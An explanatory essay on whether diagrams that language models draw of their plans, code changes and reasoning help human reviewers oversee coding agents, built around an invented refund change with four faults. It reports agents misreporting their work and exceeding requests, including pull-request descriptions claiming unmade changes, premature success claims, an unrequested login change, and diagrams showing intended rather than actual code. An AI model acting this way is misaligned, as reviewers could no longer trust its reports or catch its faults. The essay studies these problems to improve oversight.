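# Diagrams that language models draw of their own reasoning and plans, and whether they help people oversee the models

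## What people ask models to draw, and why

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write a good deal of software. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little direction from a person along the way. Someone still has to check the result, but agents often produce code faster than anyone can read it. Some programmers therefore also ask the model to draw a diagram of the work it plans to do, the changes it has made, or the reasoning behind an answer. A page of boxes and arrows takes only a minute to look at, but it is much less certain that it helps anyone find a mistake, partly because the model that did the work usually drew the diagram too.

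Human oversight here means a person's ability to notice when a model's work is wrong or unwanted and to correct or stop it. For software, much of this happens at the pull request, a set of code changes that someone submits for review before the project merges it. The reviewer reads a diff, which lists the lines added to and removed from each file. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the help page *Pull requests* presents the diff as the way for reviewers to understand a change, and *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends going through it one file at a time, which is sensible if the reviewer has time for every file.

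*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer had told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. To isolate the effect of the AI tools, the researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after first using one with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% at first use and kept rising, to roughly one and a half times the old level on the researchers' cautious estimate.

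Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests. Compared with early 2025, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

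These review figures are trends within one firm, where conditions were unusually favourable for AI and spending on the tools was not capped. They also show that reviewers read less, which doesn't necessarily mean there were more errors. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly over the period. He and his colleagues warn that such measures miss defects that take a long time to appear, so they claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

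Evidence from public code is milder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for most of it.

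Besides code, many models write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer, also called chain of thought. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 20 textbook design exercises whose reference solutions contain 5 to 11 classes. Its traces averaged about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest had 9,632, so reading one closely takes longer than doing some of the exercises.

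Diffs can be hard to review even when they are short. Baeldung, a Java tutorial site, points out that a reviewer can follow every line of a diff and still have little idea which parts of the program now depend on which. A diff lists changes file by file, so dependencies that cross files are hard to see.

### The kinds of diagram

A sequence diagram shows the messages that parts of a system send each other, in chronological order. Each part has a vertical line and each message is an arrow from one line to another, so a reader can follow a single process, such as a flight booking, down the page from the first click to the confirmation.

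A class diagram shows the types in a program, their contents and the relations between them. For a booking system, it might have a box for users, with their names and email addresses, a box for flights, and a box for bookings, with lines linking it to the other two. It does not show what happens when the program runs, or in what order.

A bipartite graph divides items (nodes) into two groups and draws lines (edges) only between items in different groups. With requirements on the left and files on the right, an edge can mean that a file helps to meet a requirement. A requirement without an edge is then one that nobody has implemented, and a file without an edge may be a change that nobody asked for. All of these are node-link diagrams, the general name for drawings that show items as nodes and their relations as edges.

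### From text to picture

A model that writes only text can still produce a diagram, because programs such as Mermaid and the open-source tool PlantUML turn written descriptions into drawings. Mermaid runs in the web browser. GitHub has displayed Mermaid diagrams since February 2022 (GitHub, *Include diagrams in your Markdown files with Mermaid*, 2022), and they now appear in pull requests, discussions and documentation pages (GitHub, *Creating diagrams*). Joshi (2025), in *Building Custom Tooling with LLMs*, values PlantUML because its descriptions are plain text, which engineers can store and track alongside the code.

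The process has a few steps. The user's request goes to the model, along with the code or the diff. The model writes the description one token at a time, as it would write a paragraph. A parser, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, reads the description and extracts the nodes and edges, or stops with an error message if the text breaks the rules of the language. A layout program then works out where each box and arrow goes, and the browser paints them. The following lines shorten an example in Mermaid's *Sequence diagrams*:

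```
sequenceDiagram
    participant Shop
    participant Bank
    Shop->>Bank: Authorise payment
    Bank-->>Shop: Approved
```

They render as two boxes side by side, labelled "Shop" and "Bank", each with a vertical line below it. A solid arrow labelled "Authorise payment" goes from the shop's line to the bank's. A dotted arrow labelled "Approved" comes back below it, since two hyphens make a line dotted. The arrows appear in the same order as the lines of text.

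The model can also write a web page directly, using HTML, the language of web pages, and SVG, a text format that describes shapes by their coordinates. The browser still renders the page, but the model chooses the positions and sizes. This gives the model more freedom, for example to add buttons and panels, but also more ways to make boxes overlap. The two routes can be combined. Joshi found it unhelpful to see a whole complicated flow at once, and so built a viewer, with Claude's help, that splits a PlantUML sequence diagram into steps and shows each one as an SVG image.

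Suppose the model adds one more line to the example, `Bank->>Bank: Check for fraud`. Mermaid will draw an arrow looping from the bank back to itself whether or not the software checks for fraud, because the parser and layout program have no access to the software. Valid syntax therefore isn't evidence that the content is true, although a clean picture can easily make readers think it is.

Tutorials tend to focus on syntax. IBM's *Generate architecture diagrams*, written for the company's coding assistant Bob, warns that a single invalid character can break a Mermaid diagram, and advises the user to give the parser's error message back to the model. Its verification step is to confirm that the diagram code is present and preview the result. The tutorial calls the generated text a starting point to refine, but offers no procedure for checking the diagram's arrows against the code it depicts.

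Measurements of diagram quality can have the same gap. *Code2UML* (Văduva, Andreescu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which several agents draw diagrams of existing code, using 12 open-source projects and seven types of diagram for each. On average, 91.5% of the diagram files needed no syntax correction. But only 31% of the elements in the code appeared in the drawings, and only 11% did in the largest project. The researchers describe this as deliberate selection of what matters, which is reasonable for a diagram, but they concede that their measure does not distinguish intended omissions from accidental ones.

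They also report a "relationship precision" of 0.858. This measure is weaker than its name suggests, because it counts a relation as valid when both of the things it connects exist, so an arrow between two real but unrelated classes would pass.

### A plan, a change, or a line of reasoning

The subject of a drawing determines what a reader can check it against. A drawing of a plan describes code that does not exist yet. The reader can compare it with the original request and stop the agent before it writes any code, when stopping wastes the least work. But the agent may not follow the plan, so a sound drawing at this stage is weak evidence about the finished code.

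A diagram of a code change comes after the work is done, so a reader can in principle check every box and arrow against the old code, the new code and the diff between them. Baeldung describes two ways to automate the request. In one, a script runs on each pull request, passes the diff to Claude and asks it to "generate a Mermaid diagram of the affected components" with a short summary. The script can post the result as a comment for the reviewer. The other makes a similar request each time a programmer commits a change, but its sample script keeps only the first 4,000 bytes of the diff, or about a hundred lines of code. For a large change, which is where a reviewer wants the help, the model would draw only the beginning, and the reader would have no sign that the rest was missing. Baeldung calls the script simplified, and the limit is easy to raise, but a reader of the diagram would have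 to know about it first.

Reasoning is the hardest of the three to check. A reader can compare the drawing with the reasoning trace, if the trace is available, but the trace may itself differ from whatever produced the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the model's output. In the experiment by Rahmanian and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about each exercise and then wrote a class diagram in PlantUML, for a total of 60 runs. Human annotators looked for faults at every stage, and 48% of the faults they found were mismatches between the trace and the diagram. In one run, the plan in the trace included a bank account with a number and a balance, but the diagram included only the balance. In another, the diagram included a relation between factories and machines that was not in the plan.

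These diagrams showed software designs, so the result applies to drawings of reasoning only by analogy. It may also depend on the model. In 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most faults arose earlier, between the exercise and the reasoning. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to treat a diagram as new writing by the model that can introduce its own errors, rather than assume it accurately shows the earlier text.

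### Model-drawn and computed diagrams

A language model chooses and writes the nodes and edges of a model-drawn diagram, whereas an ordinary program extracts those of a computed diagram from code or logs by fixed rules. IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor, can compute a class diagram of a package or of the classes that a diff changes. Java2PlantUML does something similar from the command line. Spring Modulith, another tool that Baeldung describes, starts from the modules that developers have declared, checks that each module uses only the public parts of the others, and draws the result.

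Each arrow in a computed diagram is there because a rule found a particular import, call or declaration, and the program draws the same diagram every time it runs on the same code. But these rules can't explain why someone made a change, and nobody will study a diagram of every class in a large project. A language model can pick out the few boxes that matter and label them in plain English. This selection is why people want model-drawn diagrams, but it also means the model can leave out an important box.

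Many diagrams are partly computed and partly drawn by a model. In *Code2UML*, a parser lists a project's classes and functions, fixed rules shorten the list, and language models then decide what to draw, so the output counts as model-drawn. Reviewers can't tell from a diagram's appearance whether a model drew it, because Java2PlantUML and language models both write PlantUML, and the same renderer gives their diagrams the same style of boxes and arrows. They therefore need to know where a diagram came from before deciding how far to rely on it.

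These drawings can be judged on whether they are readable, whether they are accurate, and whether they help readers catch more errors, and doing well on one doesn't guarantee the others. The sequence diagram in IBM's tutorial shows a flight booking with ten participants and more than fifty arrows, so a tired reviewer might be unable to follow it even if every detail were correct. Checking accuracy requires comparing the diagram with the code, and readers' general impressions are a weak substitute. In *CIAO* (2026), a study of architecture documents written by a language model, developers judged the documents accurate overall, but their comments frequently mentioned incomplete or misleading diagrams, including a class diagram with some of its classes missing. Reviewers can notice a missing class only if they already know it exists, and those who read the diagram instead of the code may not.

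The third question matters most for oversight, and researchers need an experiment rather than a satisfaction survey to answer it. They need to know where the errors are, and to give some readers the diagram and others the plain text. They can then count how many errors each group finds, and how often readers identify the exact step or place where an error occurs (error localisation) rather than only sensing that something is wrong. They also have to count false alarms, which are reports of errors in correct work, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every error without distinguishing correct work from incorrect work.

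## One code change seen as a diff and as three diagrams

An invented example makes it easier to compare what the different drawings reveal. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to add refunds, with three requirements:

1. Customers can request a refund.
2. Refunds of 500 dollars or more need a manager's approval.
3. The customer gets an email when the shop pays the refund.

The agent changes 240 lines in five files: 92 in `refund.py`, 38 in `approval.py`, 28 in `mail.py`, 2 in `login.py` and 80 in `test_refund.py`. All the tests pass, but they only try refunds of 100 dollars. The change has four faults:

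- **Order:** the code sends the money before it checks for approval.
- **Login:** the agent altered the login file, though nobody asked for that.
- **Threshold:** the code asks for approval when a refund is over 500 dollars, so a refund of exactly 500 goes out without a manager seeing it.
- **Mail:** the refund class depends on one mail provider's class instead of the interface that the rest of the shop uses.

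### The diff

These are the relevant lines, slightly simplified. A plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a removed one.

```diff
refund.py
+ from mail import AcmeMailer
+ class Refund:
+     def __init__(self, payments, approval):
+         self.payments = payments
+         self.approval = approval
+         self.mailer = AcmeMailer()
+     def process(self, customer, amount):
+         self.payments.send(customer, amount)
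+         self.approval.require(customer, amount)
+         self.mailer.send(customer, "refund paid")

approval.py
+     def require(self, customer, amount):
+         if amount > 500:
+             self.ask_manager(customer, amount)

login.py
- SESSION_MINUTES = 30
+ SESSION_MINUTES = 480
```

If the manager refuses, `ask_manager` raises an error to stop the refund, but by then the code has already sent the money. Swapping the `payments.send` and `approval.require` lines would fix this order fault. The threshold fault is a single missing character (`>` should be `>=`). The login change keeps customers logged in for eight hours instead of thirty minutes, which is a risk on a shared computer.

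The mail fault involves the shop's `Mailer` interface, a list of functions that every mail provider's class must offer. Code that relies only on `Mailer` keeps working when the shop switches provider, but the new refund code creates an `AcmeMailer` itself, so someone would have to rewrite it.

All four faults are in the diff, but they are harder to find than the excerpt suggests, because a reviewer would see these 15 lines among 225 others. Recognising some of the faults also takes information that isn't in the diff. A reader can't tell that `> 500` is wrong without remembering the exact requirement, and `AcmeMailer()` looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that `Mailer` exists. The diff doesn't show the `Mailer` interface because the agent didn't change it.

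### The sequence diagram

Here is a sequence diagram of a 600-dollar refund, in Mermaid's notation:

```
sequenceDiagram
    Customer->>Refund: Request 600 dollars
    Refund->>Payments: Send 600 dollars
    Refund->>Approval: Require approval
    Approval->>Manager: Approve 600 dollars?
    Manager-->>Approval: Yes
    Refund->>AcmeMailer: Email the customer
```

A shop manager who has never read Python could now easily see that the steps are in the wrong order, because the arrow that sends the money comes above the arrow that requires approval.

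The login file plays no part in processing a refund, so it doesn't appear. The mail fault is also invisible, because correct code would produce the same arrow. That code would refer to the `Mailer` interface, but an `AcmeMailer` would still send the message when the program ran.

The threshold fault does not appear because 600 dollars is above the limit under either rule. A diagram of a 500-dollar refund would expose the mistake because it would have no manager in it, but someone would have to think to ask for that amount.

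A sequence diagram can also include conditions. Bito's *Interaction diagram*, which documents a tool that draws a sequence diagram of each pull request, describes dotted boxes that separate the "if" and "else" branches. A careful reader could check a box labelled "amount over 500" against the requirement, but the equally accurate label "large refund" would hide the fault.

The level of detail in Bito's diagram also depends on the size of the change. A box may stand for a single class or function in a small change, but for a broader part of the system in a large one, to keep the diagram readable. If the refund code were part of a 3,000-line pull request, one box called "Refunds" might cover both payment and approval, and the diagram would no longer show the order of the calls inside it. A reviewer could therefore see the order fault in the diagram of a small pull request but not in that of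 a large one, even though the faulty lines are identical.

### The class diagram

A class diagram of the same code looks like this:

```
classDiagram
    class Mailer
    <<interface>> Mailer
    Refund --> Payments
    Refund --> Approval
    Refund --> AcmeMailer
    AcmeMailer ..|> Mailer
```

The plain arrows mean "depends on", and the dotted one means that `AcmeMailer` provides the functions on the `Mailer` list. The arrow from `Refund` goes straight to `AcmeMailer`, but a reader who knows the shop's conventions would expect it to go to `Mailer`.

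This is the one fault that the class diagram shows better than the diff does, and it does so by including `Mailer`, a class that the agent never touched. If the model drew only the changed classes, `Mailer` would be absent and the arrow to `AcmeMailer` would look ordinary. Baeldung notes that tools that generate diagrams from code can detect classes and packages but not the boundaries that the developers intended, so they would draw the arrow correctly without marking it as a mistake.

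The other three faults don't appear in the class diagram, which doesn't show the order of events or any conditions. The length of a login session is a number in a file, so changing it adds no class or dependency.

### The graph of requirements and files

The bipartite graph has the three requirements on one side and the five files on the other. It fits in a table, where each "X" is an edge and means that the file contains the main code for the requirement or a test of it.

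| Requirement | `refund.py` | `approval.py` | `mail.py` | `login.py` | `test_refund.py` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a refund | X | | | | X |
| Manager's approval from 500 dollars | | X | | | |
| Email to the customer | | | X | | |

The agent has drawn four of the 15 possible edges. The column for `login.py` is empty, so a reader would immediately wonder why the agent changed that file. An unmet requirement would be just as noticeable, as an empty row. The table also gives a small clue about the threshold, because no edge joins the approval requirement to the tests.

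The graph doesn't show whether the code meets a requirement correctly. `approval.py` has an edge even though it gets the limit wrong, and so does `refund.py`, which contains the order and mail faults.

Engineers checked for these gaps long before language models existed. *SWE-052*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to maintain links in both directions between requirements, designs, code and tests. The exact links depend on the class of software. NASA warns that managing them can take a lot of labour, which is a good reason to consider giving the job to a model.

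Even so, asking a model for a bipartite graph of requirements and files doesn't seem to be an established practice, and there appears to be no documented case of a reviewer asking for one by name. The requests in IBM's tutorial are for class, sequence and use case diagrams. The sample prompts in Ona's *Mermaid diagrams*, the documentation for another coding agent, are for an architecture diagram, a sequence diagram, a dependency graph and a diagram of how database tables are related.

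The closest recent work, *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), builds such mappings for agents that receive one new requirement after another for the same project. Before the agent starts to edit, the system gives it a list of the files that each requirement is likely to involve. A round counted as a success only if all the tests passed, including those for earlier requirements. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the success rate rose from 14% to 36% in one agent program and from 45% to 55% in another, Claude Code. With Qwen3.7-Max, it didn't improve. *RepoTrace* did not test whether people reading the mapping find more faults.

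They also found that in failed rounds after the first, 55% of the source files that agents modified were files that the benchmark's human-written solution left unchanged. However, a solution that changes different files can also be correct, and the share was only about a third in a sample of 30 rounds that the researchers replayed.

Their two detailed examples are more useful for judging the graph, because a check for empty rows and columns would probably miss both. In one, the agent had to change how a program undoes its work. The human solution edited `pipeline.sh`, but the agent rewrote a shared file, `pipeline.py`, and lost an unrelated command. The agent rewrote the file while working on the requirement, so the graph would presumably have an edge between the two. In the other, the agent had to report the measurements that preceded each anomaly. It added a field to the output but not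 the code that collects the values, so the field stayed empty. The requirement would still have edges to two files, so only a reader who already knew that a third file had to change would notice the missing edge.

More informative edges might help. *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Tao and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a bug-fixing system whose graph uses a "violates" edge where code conflicts with a requirement and an "advisory" edge for weaker signals. A "violates" edge between the approval requirement and `approval.py` would reveal the threshold fault if the model had noticed it. But the quality of such records is a concern. After the fix, the system writes a short note on what remains wrong. In 138 of the 222 cases with a usable note, the description of the problem was a stock phrase such as "No clear relationship found".

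### Which view exposes which fault

| Fault | Diff | Sequence diagram | Class diagram | Requirements and files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes out before approval | Yes, in the order of two lines | Yes, clearly | No | No |
| Unrequested login change | Yes, to a reader who compares it with the request | No | No | Yes, an empty column |
| "Over 500" instead of "500 or more" | Yes, in one character | Only if a label gives the exact condition | No | No |
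| Refund class depends on one mail provider | Yes, to a reader who knows about `Mailer` | No | Yes, if `Mailer` is in the drawing | No |

Each diagram makes one fault much easier to see, and no diagram reliably shows the threshold. This is partly because the example was built with one fault suited to each diagram, so the table can't show how often the diagrams would help with real changes.

It matters who picks the type of diagram. In *Visualize Pull Requests as Diagrams*, a post on the blog of the drawing tool ToDiagram, Sarac (2026) recommends giving the model a diff and letting it decide which kind of diagram explains the change best. If a model had chosen a sequence diagram for the refund code, the reviewer would have started with a diagram that left out the mail and login faults. Sarac advises reviewers to study the diagram and then verify the code, which is good advice as long as they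 do both.

### When the agent draws what it intended

So far, the drawings have matched the code. Now suppose that the agent draws the refund process it meant to build:

```
sequenceDiagram
    Customer->>Refund: Request 600 dollars
    Refund->>Approval: Require approval
    Approval->>Manager: Approve 600 dollars?
    Manager-->>Approval: Yes
    Refund->>Payments: Send 600 dollars
    Refund->>AcmeMailer: Email the customer
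```

The drawing no longer shows the order fault, but the code still sends the money first. A model can easily make this mistake because its input usually includes the request and the plan along with the code, and both describe the right order. The agent could make the same mistake elsewhere by copying "500 dollars or more" from the requirement into a label, or by pointing the arrow in the class diagram at `Mailer`. A reviewer would then be worse off than with no diagram, because they would have seen what looks like evidence that the approval step works.

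Coding agents sometimes describe changes that they didn't make. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the code. About 1.7% of the descriptions clearly didn't match, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description included changes that the agent had not made, and in 22% it understated the scope of the change.

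These were text descriptions, and diagrams could be better or worse. The 1.7% is also a poor measure of mistakes as fine as the one in the refund drawing. It comes from an automatic score based on the length of the description relative to the amount of code, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. A description saying that the shop checks for approval before paying would pass all three tests. In a hand-labelled sample, the score missed 45% of even the coarser mismatches it was built to find.

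Evidence from developers' conversations with agents supports the same conclusion. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 episodes, and when people checked a sample, 93% were genuine. The agent had misreported its work in 23% of the episodes, typically by claiming success too early. In 10% it had gone beyond the request, as with the login file. These percentages cover only problems that developers noticed and objected to, so they don't measure how often such faults occur in agents' work overall.

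A single edge can make the graph of requirements and files misleading. Suppose the agent joins "Request a refund" to `login.py` and explains that customers must log in before requesting one. The explanation is true and the edge fills the empty column, but neither explains why a session should last eight hours. An edge to a whole file doesn't show which changes to that file the requirement needed and which were unrelated.

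A file without an edge isn't always a fault, so the agent may sometimes be right to add one. NASA calls such items "orphans" and tells the project team to discuss them with the staff responsible for quality. If they decide that the item is necessary, they add the missing requirement. For the login change, somebody would have to write down that sessions should last eight hours, and a colleague could object. If the agent quietly adds an edge instead, nobody gets the chance to object. The reviewer can restore that chance by asking for a reason beside each edge and comparing it with the changed lines, which would take a few seconds for `login.py`.

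### Many changes, one drawing

A drawing that shows what the code was meant to do, rather than what it does, is inaccurate, and someone can correct it by comparing it with the code. But even an accurate drawing can leave things out.

Many different code changes can produce the same diagram. Two versions of the refund code, one with `> 500` and the other with `>= 500`, have the same class diagram, the same graph of requirements and files, and the same sequence diagram for a 600-dollar refund. A reviewer who sees only these diagrams can't tell the two versions apart. Approving both lets a fault through, and rejecting both raises a false alarm about the correct version. More care or experience won't help, because the diagrams don't show which comparison the code uses.

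The order fault is another example. The `process` function makes three calls, which send the money, require approval and email the customer. Only one of the six possible orders is right: approval, then payment, then the email saying that the shop has paid. All six have the same class diagram and the same graph of requirements and files. That graph has 15 possible edges, so it can take 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, forms, far fewer than the number of ways to write 240 lines of code.

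Using several diagrams helps because two changes look the same only if they match in every diagram. Brooks (1986) gives a reason for needing more than one in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to build. A floor plan can follow the shape of a building, but he writes that the structure of software is "not one, but several, general directed graphs, superimposed one upon another", including the flow of control, the flow of data, dependencies and the sequence of events. In the refund example, the class diagram shows some of the dependencies and the sequence diagram shows one sequence of events. Together with the graph of requirements and files, they expose three of the four faults, but not the one in the threshold.

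Brooks goes further and argues that descriptions of software that leave out its complexity often leave out its essence. This is true of the threshold, where the omitted detail decides whether a manager sees a refund. But Brooks seems too pessimistic about the order fault, since whether the shop checks for approval before it pays is surely essential too, and six lines of Mermaid can show it. His argument is a good reason not to approve a change from diagrams alone, but a weaker reason to avoid diagrams altogether.

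A diff doesn't lose information about the change in this way. Anyone who has the old code and the diff can reconstruct the new code exactly, so two versions that differ by one character have different diffs. However, the reviewer has to find that character.

### Which omissions are useful

A diagram that included every detail would be as long as the code, so some details have to be left out. One reasonable test is to omit a detail only if no version of it could change the reader's decision. The sequence diagram leaves out variable names, the layout of the email and how the program stores a refund request. A reader who wants to know when money leaves the shop doesn't need these details, and can see the whole process on one screen.

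Leaving out `Mailer` can help a reader check the order of payment and approval, but it hides the fault from someone checking how hard it would be to change mail provider. Conditions are riskier to omit. If a requirement contains a number, a limit or an exception, the reader can ask the agent to quote the matching line of code in the diagram instead of paraphrasing it. The reader can then compare the label `amount > 500` with "500 dollars or more".

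Bito labels the boxes in its diagrams by impact, and describes low-impact changes as localised and unlikely to affect other parts of the system. A two-line edit to `login.py` affects every customer who logs in, even though it looks localised. It is also the only change unrelated to refunds, and a summary that left out small changes would omit it.

Omissions do less harm when the reader knows about them. The agent could add a short note under the sequence diagram saying "Not shown: `login.py`, 2 lines; `test_refund.py`, 80 lines". This would alert the reader to the login change but not to the threshold, which is in a file that the diagram covers.

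Readers also need to know whether a missing edge means there is no connection or the tool failed to find one. In one project that Liu and colleagues describe, their system listed 13 source files with no dependencies between them, and reported to the agent that nothing else depended on the files it was about to change. Yet `main.go` called a function in `schedule.go`. The researchers acknowledge that an empty list of dependencies doesn't prove there are none, but in a drawing, two boxes with no line between them look the same whether there is no dependency or the tool missed it.

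## Engineers who ask for visual plans and walkthroughs

The refund example is fictional, but several experienced engineers have described asking models for similar drawings in their own work. In May 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published the essay *Using Claude Code: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of HTML*. He prefers that agents write plans and explanations as web pages instead of Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists.

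According to InfoQ's *HTML Increasingly Better Than Markdown at Keeping Humans Engaged in Agentic Loops*, he found Markdown files of more than a hundred lines hard to read, and noticed he was reading plans less closely as Claude took on more of the work. He wanted to stay involved in Claude's choices, and found that web pages with drawings, tables and buttons kept him reading.

### Plans and pull requests as web pages

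*Thariq Shihipar on Replacing Markdown with HTML for AI-Powered Development* (Vo, 2026) describes one of Shihipar's projects with Claude. Claude first produced a page of eight ideas, each with a small mock-up and a note on its risks. Shihipar chose a tool that turns a data file into a dashboard of charts, and Claude asked him questions to work out the requirements. He then asked for the plan as a web page, with excerpts, mock-ups, code and anything else that would give him context. The resulting page included code excerpts, pictures of the interface and diagrams of the file structure. In another sample prompt, he asks for a drawing of the data flow, meaning which parts of the program pass data to which. Claude makes these drawings before it changes the code.

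The plan also contained rules for matching types of data to types of chart, some of which seemed arbitrary to Shihipar. He asked Claude for a second page just for editing the rules, with dropdown lists and a button that copied the result as Markdown. So he caught something he disliked before the agent wrote the code, but this is only one case, and he might have objected to the same rules in a text file.

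For a finished change, Shihipar asks Claude for a page that contains the diff. In a prompt that Willison (2026) quotes, he says he doesn't know one part of the code well and asks Claude to focus on it, "render the actual diff", write notes in the margin and colour its findings by severity. The essay's companion gallery, *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, has twenty sample pages and argues that Markdown loses the spatial layout of diffs and call graphs (drawings of which functions call which). Shihipar attaches an explanatory page to every pull request he makes, and thinks this often works better than GitHub's own view of a diff.

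If a page includes the whole diff, a reader can find any fault there that they could find in the diff. However, a model that types out the diff may drop or alter a line. The colours also depend on what the model detected. If it missed the threshold fault in the refund code, it would leave `amount > 500` uncoloured, and a reader who has learned to look for colour might overlook that line.

### The argument from attention

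Shihipar argues that people can correct a plan only if they read it, and that they are more likely to read a good web page than a long text file. Vo agrees, and writes that the better presentation holds his attention long enough for him to catch bad assumptions.

The worry about attention is reasonable. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid developers refused a clearly dangerous command mixed in with the agent's permission requests. But approving a command takes one click, so the figure is weak evidence of how people read plans.

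A web page that leaves out parts of a plan could still help a reviewer catch more faults. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hurried reviewer reaches the faulty part of a long text plan 20% of the time and recognises the fault in half of those cases. They catch 10% of the faults. Now suppose a web page leaves out half the faults, but the reviewer reads the relevant part 80% of the time and still recognises half the faults they reach. They catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

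A careful reviewer, who reaches the faulty part of the text 90% of the time, catches 45% of the faults by reading the text but only 25% by reading the web page, even if they read every word of it. The page therefore helps a hurried reviewer, but a careful one catches fewer faults if the page replaces the full text instead of coming before it.

Nobody has published real values for this calculation. Shihipar doesn't count the faults he finds or misses with either format, and neither do the other engineers whose accounts follow. He is also a skilled user who chose the method himself and works for the company that makes the agent. His account is decent evidence that a web page can hold the attention of someone like him, but it doesn't show whether he catches more faults that way.

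### Cognitive debt and Willison's walkthroughs

A person who reads every plan may still lose track of the program as a whole. In February 2026 the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey helped to popularise the term "cognitive debt" for this problem. Programmers already used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt, as Storey (2026) explains it, is a loss of understanding among developers. Even when agents write readable code, the people responsible for it may no longer know what it is supposed to do, how it works or how to change it.

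Storey's main example is a student team that was building a product over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, they couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why the team had made certain decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. She doesn't say how much of the code came from AI, and the code may also have been messy. She suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release. She also asks how to measure cognitive debt, so it is too early to claim that diagrams reduce it.

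The programmer Simon Willison had been adding whole features to some projects by prompting, without reviewing the code. He reports that this worked surprisingly well until he began to get lost in the projects (Willison, 2026). Each new feature became harder to reason about, and he lost confidence in his decisions about what to do next.

One remedy Willison uses is a linear walkthrough, a document that takes the reader through a program in a sensible order. In *Linear walkthroughs*, he describes a slide presentation app that he had built with Claude Code and published before realising that he had no idea how it worked. He asked a new Claude Code session to explain the app using Showboat, a tool he had written for making this kind of document. One Showboat command adds a paragraph to the document, and another runs a command on the computer and inserts both the command and its output.

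Willison told the agent to use this second command for every code excerpt, so that it would copy lines directly from the files instead of retyping them and perhaps making some up. He says the document covered all six source files in detail and taught him a lot. The method would also work for Shihipar's annotated diffs, since a program could insert the changed lines and the model would write only the notes. This prevents copying errors in the excerpts, but the model could still explain the code wrongly or choose the wrong parts to excerpt.

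A walkthrough wasn't enough for another project, a program that draws word clouds. Claude's report said the program used "Archimedean spiral placement", which didn't help Willison much. A linear walkthrough made the code's structure clearer, but he still had no feel for how the program placed the words. Willison writes in *Interactive explanations* that he finally understood it when he saw an animation. The animation shows the program placing a small box for each word near the centre and checking whether it overlaps a word already there. If it does, the program moves the box outwards along a spiral and checks again.

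He got the animation by giving Claude Code a link to the walkthrough, so a mistake in the walkthrough could have carried over unless the model also reread the code. Still, he wanted to understand an algorithm, and animation suits a process that repeats the same few steps.

Both explanations described whole programs rather than diffs, and in practice they replaced reading most of the code. Willison thinks an explanation is unnecessary for simple features, such as one that fetches data and displays it, because he can try the feature and glance at the code. He saves explanations for parts where the details matter.

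### Litt's explanations and quizzes

Storey had wondered in a follow-up post whether shared understanding would become the limit on how well teams perform. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, gave a conference talk on a similar idea that July. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) distinguishes understanding code to verify it from understanding it to participate. He expects agents to take over more of the verification. But a project goes through many rounds of work, and someone who doesn't understand the last round will have fewer good ideas for the next.

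Unlike Shihipar's argument, this one would hold even if agents stopped making mistakes. It matters for oversight because correct work can still be unwanted. An agent might meet all three refund requirements when store credit would have been better for the shop, and the people most likely to suggest store credit are those who know how the shop's payments work.

Litt uses a prompt called *Explain Diff*, which he has published. It asks the model for a page with four parts:

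- **Background:** how the existing system works.
- **Intuition:** the main idea of the change, with diagrams and small examples.
- **Code:** a walkthrough of the changes in an order that makes sense.
- **Quiz:** five multiple-choice questions.

The prompt recommends a few kinds of diagram that the model can reuse throughout the page, such as a simplified picture of the app's screen or a drawing of how data moves between parts of the system. It also tells the model to include example data, which makes a diagram easier to follow. But the choice of example can determine which faults are visible, as with the 600-dollar refund.

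In Litt's example, a change to a game about drawing Zen gardens switches the view from directly overhead to an angle. The page lets him drag rocks around and watch their coordinates change. He warns that interactive features like this can be "kind of slop", and recommends them only when they show something that a still picture can't. The page also contains excerpts of the code, but Litt still reads the diff, always after the explanation.

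Litt added the quiz because he had read code and wrongly believed he understood it. He told the audience that he once sent a colleague a pull request he thought he understood, then couldn't answer her most basic question about it. He now sends agents' code to colleagues only after he passes the quiz, which he says has exposed gaps in his understanding surprisingly often.

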